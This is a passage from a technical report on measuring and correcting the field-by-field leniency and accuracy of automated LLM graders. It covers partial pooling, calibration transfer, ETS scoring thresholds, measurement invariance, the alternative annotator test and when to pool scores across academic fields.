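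It is therefore sensible to decide first how many labels each field gets, then sample evenly across the grader's scores within the field. Giving fields very different numbers of labels is justified only if there is good evidence that the grader is worse in some of them. Liu and colleagues also found that a smaller error in each system's score didn't always make it easier to pick the best system.

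### Borrowing strength between fields

With only 20 labels in a field, the estimate of the grader's leniency there is very uncertain. Statisticians often deal with this by partial pooling, also called borrowing strength, which moves each group's estimate part of the way towards the average of all the groups. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) gives the standard formula:

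$$\hat\eta = \rho X + (1-\rho)\,m, \qquad \rho = \frac{v}{v+\tau^2}$$

Here $X$ is the group's own estimate, $m$ is the average over groups, $v$ is the variance of the true values between groups and $\tau^2$ is the sampling variance of $X$.

Suppose a grader is 4 points too lenient on average, and its true leniency varies between fields with a standard deviation of 5 points. In history, the leniency estimated from 20 labels is 16 points, with a standard error of 10. Then $\rho$ is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and the pooled estimate for history is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 points. If the same 16 points had come from 400 labels, the standard error would be about 2.2 and the pooled estimate would be 14 points.

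Partial pooling assumes that the fields are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests the grader will behave differently in one of them. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) stresses that the benefit comes from a real structure connecting the groups. If the fields are nine sciences and one humanities subject, history, the average of the sciences may be a poor guide to history. Pooling would then hide much of the grader's leniency in history, where a user most needs to know about it.

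Medical statisticians have developed more cautious versions of this method for clinical trials with several groups of patients. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes one version that borrows less information from the other groups when the groups differ widely, and another that sorts the groups into clusters and borrows only within each cluster. A user of an automated grader could likewise pool physics with chemistry, and history with philosophy, while keeping the two pairs separate.

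*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) considers trials with about 10 to 30 groups and cites evidence that partial pooling can predict results better than separate estimates. Two or three fields provide too little information to estimate how much fields differ, so collecting more labels is safer.

### Scoring relative to the field average

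Without expert labels, a user can still subtract each field's average from the grader's scores. This removes the grader's leniency in the field, but it also removes any real difference between fields, because the average contains both.

In the earlier example of six invented essays, subtraction gives the three essays in each field scores of −2, 0 and 2. No pair of chemistry and history essays is now in the wrong order, but the new scores tie three pairs in which the experts preferred the history essay. Subtraction also removes the one-point lead that the experts gave history on average. The new scores would be the same if the history essays had been three points better.

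Thelwall and Kurt advise comparing each journal article with others from its own field and year, which gives up comparisons between fields. This suits a university that wants to find the strongest articles in every field. The university can't use the corrected scores to judge whether its historians do better work than its chemists, because every field now has an average of zero. Dividing by the spread of scores in each field also assumes that quality varies by the same amount within every field.

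Subtracting field averages also does not correct the reversal between systems A and B. Both systems answered the same questions, so both lose the same number of points in each field, and B keeps its false lead. If experts can score even a modest sample in each field, it is better to estimate the grader's leniency in that field and subtract only that.

### Using a correction from another field

A user with labels in one field may hope to use the same correction in another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and general knowledge, with 40 items each. Eight small open models judged the answers, giving a probability that each was correct. For every judge and every ordered pair of tasks, the researchers fitted a correction on 24 items from one task and tested it on 24 from the other,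 for a total of 448 tests.

They measured errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The judges' raw probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414. Temperature scaling adjusts one number, which controls how far the probabilities lie from 50%. Platt scaling also adjusts a second number, which moves all the probabilities up or down.

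| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Tests it made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, from 16 labels on the same task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt, from 16 labels on the same task | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling transferred fairly well between tasks, but Platt scaling did not, probably because the judges were overconfident on most tasks, while the upward or downward shift that Platt scaling adds depended on how many answers were correct in each task. Using sixteen labels from the task itself gave the best result.

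A judge that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25, which is far better than the uncorrected judges and about the same as the best correction (0.243). Much of the improvement may therefore come from making weak judges less confident. Temperature scaling also doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

Stronger judges gained less from calibration on other tasks. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened results in 55% of the tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score (lower is better) by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the same task lowered it by the same amount.

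Afrin and Shihab also asked whether a difference in the share of correct answers between two tasks could predict that a correction would fail. The correlation was weak (0.25) and nearly vanished when another model wrote the answers. Their statistical test for failed corrections caught only 13% of them, even with 1,024 labels. A user is better off using a few labels to make a new correction than to check whether an old one still works.

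These tasks are not academic fields, and the labels came from automatic rules rather than experts, with a small language model deciding some borderline cases. The results are good evidence that corrections can fail to transfer, but they don't show how often that would happen between fields such as chemistry and law.

### A correction for retail and telecom

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) looked for a simple way to correct LLM judges' scores in customer service. People and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 120 retail and 122 telecom conversations with automated voice agents on measures such as safety, efficiency and recovery from errors. The researchers then compared the average human and LLM scores across ten measures.

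In retail, the correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, but in telecom it was 0.30 and 0.59. Singh and colleagues conclude that multiplying each LLM score by one constant and adding another is a well-supported correction in retail, but that telecom may also need clearer rubrics. In telecom, the judges' scores differed most from people's on safety. People gave an average of 0.99 for asking permission before irreversible actions, while both judges gave about 0.2.

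The correlations overstate the case for retail. Nine of the ten measures mostly lie between 0 and 1, but the tenth, the number of turns needed to recover from an error, averages 2.5 in retail. Without the tenth measure, the published scores give correlations of about 0.70 and 0.76 in retail and 0.43 and 0.44 in telecom, so retail is still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

The correlations also compare ten measures, not individual conversations, so they can't show whether a correction would work for one measure from one conversation to the next. Singh and colleagues didn't test the correction. A company could test it by fitting it on half of its human-scored conversations and checking it on the other half.

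### Changing the grader instead

Improving the grader in a field where it performs poorly can help more than correcting its scores. If the chemistry grader's specificity rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the correction would multiply the sampling variance by 2.8 instead of 6.25.

In ProfBench, Wang and colleagues set their judge's reasoning effort by field after noticing that gpt-oss-120b did better with high effort in physics, chemistry and questions of style, and with low effort on most other criteria. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 in each field. The "favouritism" column gives the gap in leniency between the AI systems it graded most and least generously.

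| Reasoning effort | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting | All | Favouritism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 89.5 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 3.0 points | $0.88 |
| Low | 86.0 | 67.2 | 72.1 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 0.6 points | $0.50 |
| Set by field and type of criterion | 89.5 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 0.5 points | $0.70 |

Agreement with the experts rose by only 0.3 points compared with using high effort in every field, and chemistry didn't improve at all. The larger benefit was fairer treatment of the three AI systems at a lower cost. Wang and colleagues chose the settings after seeing results on the same data, so some of the gain may be luck.

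When a grader errs in a field because it lacks knowledge or the criteria are vague, reference answers or more specific rubrics for that field are a better remedy. A team could also use a specialist judge in each field, but it would have to measure and correct each judge separately. A specialist isn't always better. SCI-Verifier-8B beat GPT-5 in physics but not in chemistry.

The old error rates don't apply to a changed grader, but the expert labels remain useful. Fiedler points out that a team can replace the grader without collecting new labels by running the new grader on the answers already labelled. This works as long as the team didn't tune the new grader on those answers.

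## When to keep results to a single field

Whether a user can combine scores from several fields depends on what the user wants to compare. A user who is ranking only chemistry essays needs a grader that puts them in the right order. A user who is choosing the best essay from both chemistry and history also needs a score of 7 to represent the same quality in both fields.

### Order, gaps and levels

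Psychometricians, who study how tests measure abilities, call the property behind such comparisons measurement invariance. A test has it if people of equal ability can expect the same score whichever group they belong to. For an automated grader, the groups are fields and the ability is the quality of the work. A simple model of the grader's score in field $k$ is

$$g = a_k + b_k\,q + \text{error}$$

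Here $q$ is quality on a scale common to all fields, $b_k$ is the number of points the score rises when quality rises by one, and $a_k$ moves every score in the field up or down.

If $b_k$ is positive and the error is small, a user can rank work within the field. This corresponds roughly to configural invariance, the weakest standard form of measurement invariance. If $b_k$ is also the same in every field (metric invariance), the user can compare gaps across fields, such as how much two students improved. The user can compare levels or pool scores only if $a_k$ is the same in every field too (scalar invariance).

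Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in chemistry, while in history $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 0.5.

| True quality | Chemistry score | History score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 |

A student who revises an essay so that its true quality rises from 6 to 8 gains two points in chemistry and one in history. Essays with a true quality of 4 get the same score in both fields, so someone who checked only weak essays would find no difference.

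Pass rates follow the same model, with $a = 1-c$ and $b = s+c-1$, where $s$ is sensitivity and $c$ is specificity. System B came out wrongly ahead in the earlier physics and chemistry benchmark because $b$ differed between the two fields. A difference in $a$ alone would not have caused this error, because both systems answered the same questions.

Expert labels can show whether a grader follows the experts in the same way in each field, but not whether a chemist's 7 and a historian's 7 stand for equal quality. Showing that the two scores are equivalent requires a link between the fields, such as work that both groups of experts have marked, or a measure that means the same thing in every field, like the share of questions answered correctly.

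### The ETS thresholds

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) restates rules that Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed in 2012 for deciding whether an automated score is good enough to use.

| Check | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between grader and human | At least 0.70 |
| Shortfall from the kappa between two humans | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardized mean difference, all test takers | Less than 0.10 or 0.15 |
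| Standardized mean difference, each subgroup | Less than 0.10 or 0.15 |

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still cites the first rule as the generally accepted minimum. ETS says that no single threshold suits every test. It advises stricter thresholds when the stakes are high or when one automated score makes up much of the result, and it wants everyone involved to agree on the thresholds before the evaluation. In one of its case studies, ETS accepted a question with a difference of 0.12 for one racial or ethnic group and dropped another at 0.145 that also had troublesome wording and poor statistics overall.

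The first two rules can contradict each other when applied field by field. If two historians agree with a kappa of only 0.50, a grader that gave every essay its true score (the average over all possible historians) would reach about 0.67 with any one of them and fail the first rule. Yet a grader with a kappa of 0.41 would pass the second. Uto therefore calculates the highest attainable kappa separately for each dataset, from the scores of its two human raters.

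ETS also recommends comparing the grader with the true score, which can be done statistically when at least some work has two human scores. Its preferred measure is the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). This is the share of the error that the grader removes, compared with guessing the average score for every piece of work. Casabianca and colleagues split it into three parts:

$$\text{PRMSE} = \rho^2 - \rho^2(1-\gamma)^2 - \delta^2$$

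Here $\rho$ is the grader's correlation with the true score, and $\delta$ is the grader's leniency in standard deviations of the true score. The term $\gamma$ is 1 when the grader's scores have the spread that minimises its error. These three parts correspond roughly to order, levels and gaps, respectively. A grader with a correlation of 0.9 and an ideal spread has a PRMSE of 0.81, which falls to 0.65 if the grader is 0.4 standard deviations too lenient.

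Casabianca and colleagues point out that developers can adjust the average and spread of a finished model's scores, but not their correlation with the true scores. It is therefore easier to correct a grader that scores a field too high or too low overall than one that ranks the field's responses in the wrong order. ETS suggests a proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) of 0.70 as the usual minimum, and 0.95 if automated scores must be interchangeable with human ones.

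The rules on average differences need the most care when applied to fields. A grader that scores chemistry essays 0.4 standard deviations too high and history essays 0.4 too low has an average difference of zero if there are equal numbers of each, so it passes the overall check. Checking each field as a subgroup reveals both errors.

For comparisons of level, the 0.15 limit should apply to the difference in leniency between fields, because meeting it in each field separately isn't enough. Differences of +0.14 and −0.14 both meet the limit, yet the two fields are 0.28 apart. With a cut-off one standard deviation above the experts' average, about 19% of the work in the first field would pass and 13% in the second.

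Measuring that difference takes a fair number of items. If the grader's scores have the same spread as the experts' and correlate with them at 0.80, 100 items in one field give a margin of about ±0.12 on the standardized difference, and 400 give about ±0.06.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a five-step test of whether an automated grader is as good a choice as hiring another expert.

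1. At least three experts and the grader score the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items.
2. Leave out one expert. For each item, check whether the grader or that expert is closer to the remaining experts. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the grader is at least as close, and the same share for the expert. Subtract an allowance from the expert's share, because human scoring costs more.
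4. Test whether the grader's share is reliably higher than the reduced share. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

The suggested allowance, which is subtracted from the human scorer's share before it is compared with the grader's, is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for untrained crowd workers. Suppose the grader is closer than a chemist on 30% of items, further away on 45% and tied on 25%. Ties count for both, so the grader's share is 55% and the chemist's is 70%. Subtracting 20 points lowers the chemist's share to 50%, so the grader passes if the sample is large enough. Because the allowance is largest for the most expert scorers, a user should set one allowance for all fields before comparing results.

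Separate tests can give quite different results from a combined one. On SummEval, a collection of human ratings of machine-written summaries, none of the six language models passed overall with basic instructions, but most passed when Calderon and colleagues tested coherence and relevance separately. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but had trouble with shape.

A pass can also be weaker evidence of reliability in a field where nearly all the work is good, because a grader could pass by giving nearly everything full marks. The model Mistral 7B passed on the factual consistency of the summaries, where humans had given the top score 89% of the time and Mistral's scores were similarly lopsided. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment for such cases.

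*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* applied the test to 631 student responses in economics and medicine, and language models passed on 90 of 103 marking criteria. The combined count would be the same whether the 13 failures were spread over both fields or all fell in medicine, so a medical school needs the separate count for medicine. The researchers also tried 523 combinations of model and instructions, and a school that picks one in advance should expect fewer passes than in the best results.

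In November 2026 the same research group published *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues), a version that doesn't need the same experts to score every item. It repeatedly draws three human scores per item, replaces one with the automated grader's, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If experts agree at 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement, the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. If they agree at 0.90, it must stay above 0.89. The standard therefore adapts to how much experts in each field agree, unlike a fixed kappa of 0.70.

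Across 20 datasets, the judges passed in 95 of 201 judge-dataset pairs when each used its best instructions. Success depended mainly on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. Omar and colleagues advise running the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a grader giving random scores can start to pass when human agreement is below 0.1.

When a grader is tested in many fields, it can fail in some by chance even if it is good in all of them. In the simulations with 100 items, a grader that was truly better than the humans passed 88% of the time. If it had that pass rate independently in each of ten fields, it would pass in all ten only 28% of the time. One failure among ten is therefore weak evidence that the grader is bad in that field, and a second sample is worth collecting.

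Neither version was designed to compare levels between fields. A grader that is slightly lenient in chemistry and slightly harsh in history can still pass in both if individual experts differ from each other by as much.

### Four possible outcomes

The following procedure combines these checks. It applies to one purpose at a time, and the user should choose the cut-offs before seeing any results.

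1. Measure how well the experts agree in each field. If they barely agree, use no automated score there until the criteria are clearer.
2. Check whether the grader orders the field's work well enough. If it doesn't, use no automated score in that field.
3. Look for evidence that expert scores have the same meaning in the fields being combined. If there is none, report the fields separately.
4. Compare $b$ and leniency between the fields. If the margins of error rule out any difference large enough to matter, pool the scores.
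5. Otherwise, correct the scores field by field. If the corrected scores are precise enough for the decision, pool them. If not, report the fields separately.

In step 4, failing to find a difference isn't enough. If the grader correlates with the experts at 0.80, 20 essays per field give a margin of about ±0.4 standard deviations on the difference in leniency, so a real difference of 0.3 would usually go undetected.

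Suppose a university wants to use an automated grader to find the best student reports in chemistry, biology and history. Two experts per field mark 200 reports from 0 to 10, and in every field a single expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2. The university requires the grader's scores to have a squared correlation of at least 0.70 with the true scores, and its leniency to differ between fields by less than 0.3 points, or 0.15 standard deviations.

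| | Chemistry | Biology | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two experts | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Correlation between grader and one expert | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Squared correlation with the true score | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rise in grader's score per true point ($b$) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Leniency in points | +0.1 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Weighted kappa with one expert | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

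The third row is the square of the second divided by the first, which corrects for disagreement between the experts. All three fields pass steps 1 and 2.

Biochemists also marked a shared batch of reports and found the chemistry and biology examiners equally strict, so those two fields pass step 3. Their values of $b$ are almost identical, but the grader is 0.7 points more lenient in biology. If the experts' average is 6 in both fields and the scores follow a bell curve, the grader would give at least 8 to about 27% of biology reports and 17% of chemistry reports.

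Subtracting each field's leniency removes that advantage. The difference in leniency has a margin of error of about ±0.23 points, within the 0.3 limit, so the university can pool chemistry and biology after correction. With only 100 reports per field, the margin would be ±0.33, and the university would have to report the two fields separately or pay for more marking.

History results should be reported separately because nobody has linked the historians' grading standard to the scientists'. The grader's kappa for history is 0.65, below the ETS minimum of 0.70, but it ranks history reports as well as it ranks biology reports. The kappa is low mainly because the grader compresses its history scores into a narrow range, which doesn't affect their order. Rejecting the grader for missing the ETS minimum would therefore discard a usable history ranking.

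Small changes in the table would lead to the other two outcomes. If leniency in biology were also +0.1, the university could pool the sciences without correction. If the grader's correlation with a historian were 0.45, its squared correlation with the true score would be 0.27, and historians would have to judge the reports themselves.

### Current practice in schools and research assessment

Two American states differ in which subjects they score automatically. Massachusetts uses automated scoring only for English essays, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, which the state's education department (DESE) updated in September 2025. Humans score the written answers in civics, mathematics and science, and the shorter ones in English. For essays in grades 3 to 8, the computer gives the first score and humans check 10%. In grade 10, the computer and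 a human each score every essay.

In 2023–24, Texas used automated scoring with human checks for all written answers in the English-language versions of its STAAR tests, and it reports on science and social studies separately from reading and writing. For reading and writing, the Texas Education Agency applied thresholds to each of the 24 questions. Exact agreement with humans could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two humans, weighted kappa at most 0.10 below, and the standardized mean difference at most 0.15 in either direction. Essay totals had no comparable human figure, so they needed a kappa of at least 0.70. All 24 questions met the criteria in spring 2024, but the share of essays that humans scored ranged from 24% to 38%, depending on the question.

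These checks each cover a single question, which has its own trained model. They are stricter than one check per subject. A school that uses one general-purpose LLM judge for every subject can't assume that Texas's results apply to it.

Research assessment has guidelines but no numerical thresholds. The Leiden Manifesto of 2015 set out ten principles for using citation counts responsibly. In *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, Thelwall (2026) finds all ten relevant to LLM scores and proposes two more, on weighing the costs of each assessment method against its benefits and on complying with copyright law when giving articles to a model.

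The advice on fields comes from the existing sixth principle, which asks evaluators to allow for differences between fields. For LLM scores, Thelwall suggests adjusting for each field's average when comparing fields, but says these differences are not yet well understood. He also considers a single article's score meaningless until an evaluator ranks it within a set. This supports ranking articles within a field much more than applying a university-wide cut-off.

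### The case against restriction

Keeping fields apart has drawbacks. Thelwall's cost-benefit principle is partly a warning against demanding the best method everywhere. The UK's REF cost £471 million, or about £7,000 for each researcher evaluated, and few organisers of smaller assessments could justify spending that much. If evaluators would otherwise just glance at a candidate's publication list, rejecting an imperfect pooled score may not make the decision fairer.

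Reporting each field separately avoids much of this loss, because it drops only the combined figure and keeps every field's result. Withholding scores altogether loses more information, so it makes sense to reserve that for fields where the grader ranks work poorly. Even a weak ranking may be useful for a low-stakes choice, such as which drafts a tutor reads first.

Small samples are a more serious problem. ETS warns that fairness checks on small subgroups can be unreliable, and a benchmark with 75 fields will have many fields with few examples. Borrowing information from similar fields helps if the user chose the groups beforehand. Where even that is impossible, the grader is best described as "untested" in that field. Pooling data across fields would narrow the margin of error, but the result wouldn't measure the grader's reliability in the user's field.

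Field borders are also partly arbitrary, and a single field can be mixed. The REF, for example, combines psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. Reliability can also vary widely between tasks. In the ETS case study with the dropped question, five questions in the same test had weighted kappas of 0.50, 0.56, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.86. If tasks vary this much, a field may be the wrong unit for a decision.

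This is a good reason to check tasks as well as fields, but it doesn't support pooling, since a user who can't trust an average for one field has less reason to trust an average for ten. A practical test is to reclassify a subject, for instance by counting biochemistry as biology instead of chemistry, and see whether the conclusion changes.

Interdisciplinary work has no obvious field, and REF panels often disagreed about articles that more than one of them assessed. An evaluator can correct such an article's score under the rules of each relevant field and show both results, because assigning the article to one field would hide a disagreement that matters to its author. If the results lead to different decisions, experts from both fields should read the article.

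The hardest objection to answer is that human experts differ between fields too. The REF's clinical medicine panel was stricter than others, yet universities still compare departments on REF results. A single grader that applied one standard to every field might even be fairer than 34 separate panels.

That could be true of a grader whose standard was uniform. But expert labels can't establish it, because they contain the differences in strictness that the grader is supposed to remove. To show it, supporters would need work that several panels had scored, or some outcome independent of the scores.

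Existing evidence also suggests that automated graders prefer certain topics and styles rather than applying a uniform standard. Thelwall warns that even the most accurate method overall might be unacceptable if it is biased against one group. Human panels differ too, so we should also be careful when pooling their scores.

### What to state when combining fields

A report that gives one figure for several fields should let a reader in any of them see whether it applies there. It should state:

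- the purpose of the combined figure, and why a score means the same in each field;
- the result for each field, its weight in the total, and how the overall ranking changes under other reasonable weights;
- the number of tasks and expert-scored items in each field, who the experts were, and how well they agreed;
- the grader's leniency and its correlation with the experts in each field, or its sensitivity and specificity for pass-or-fail verdicts, with margins of error;
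- any correction, the expert labels behind it, and the result without it;
- fields that nobody tested, and fields left out because the grader failed there;
- the model's name and version, its full instructions, and how many runs went into each score;
- the acceptance thresholds, and whether the team set them before seeing the results.
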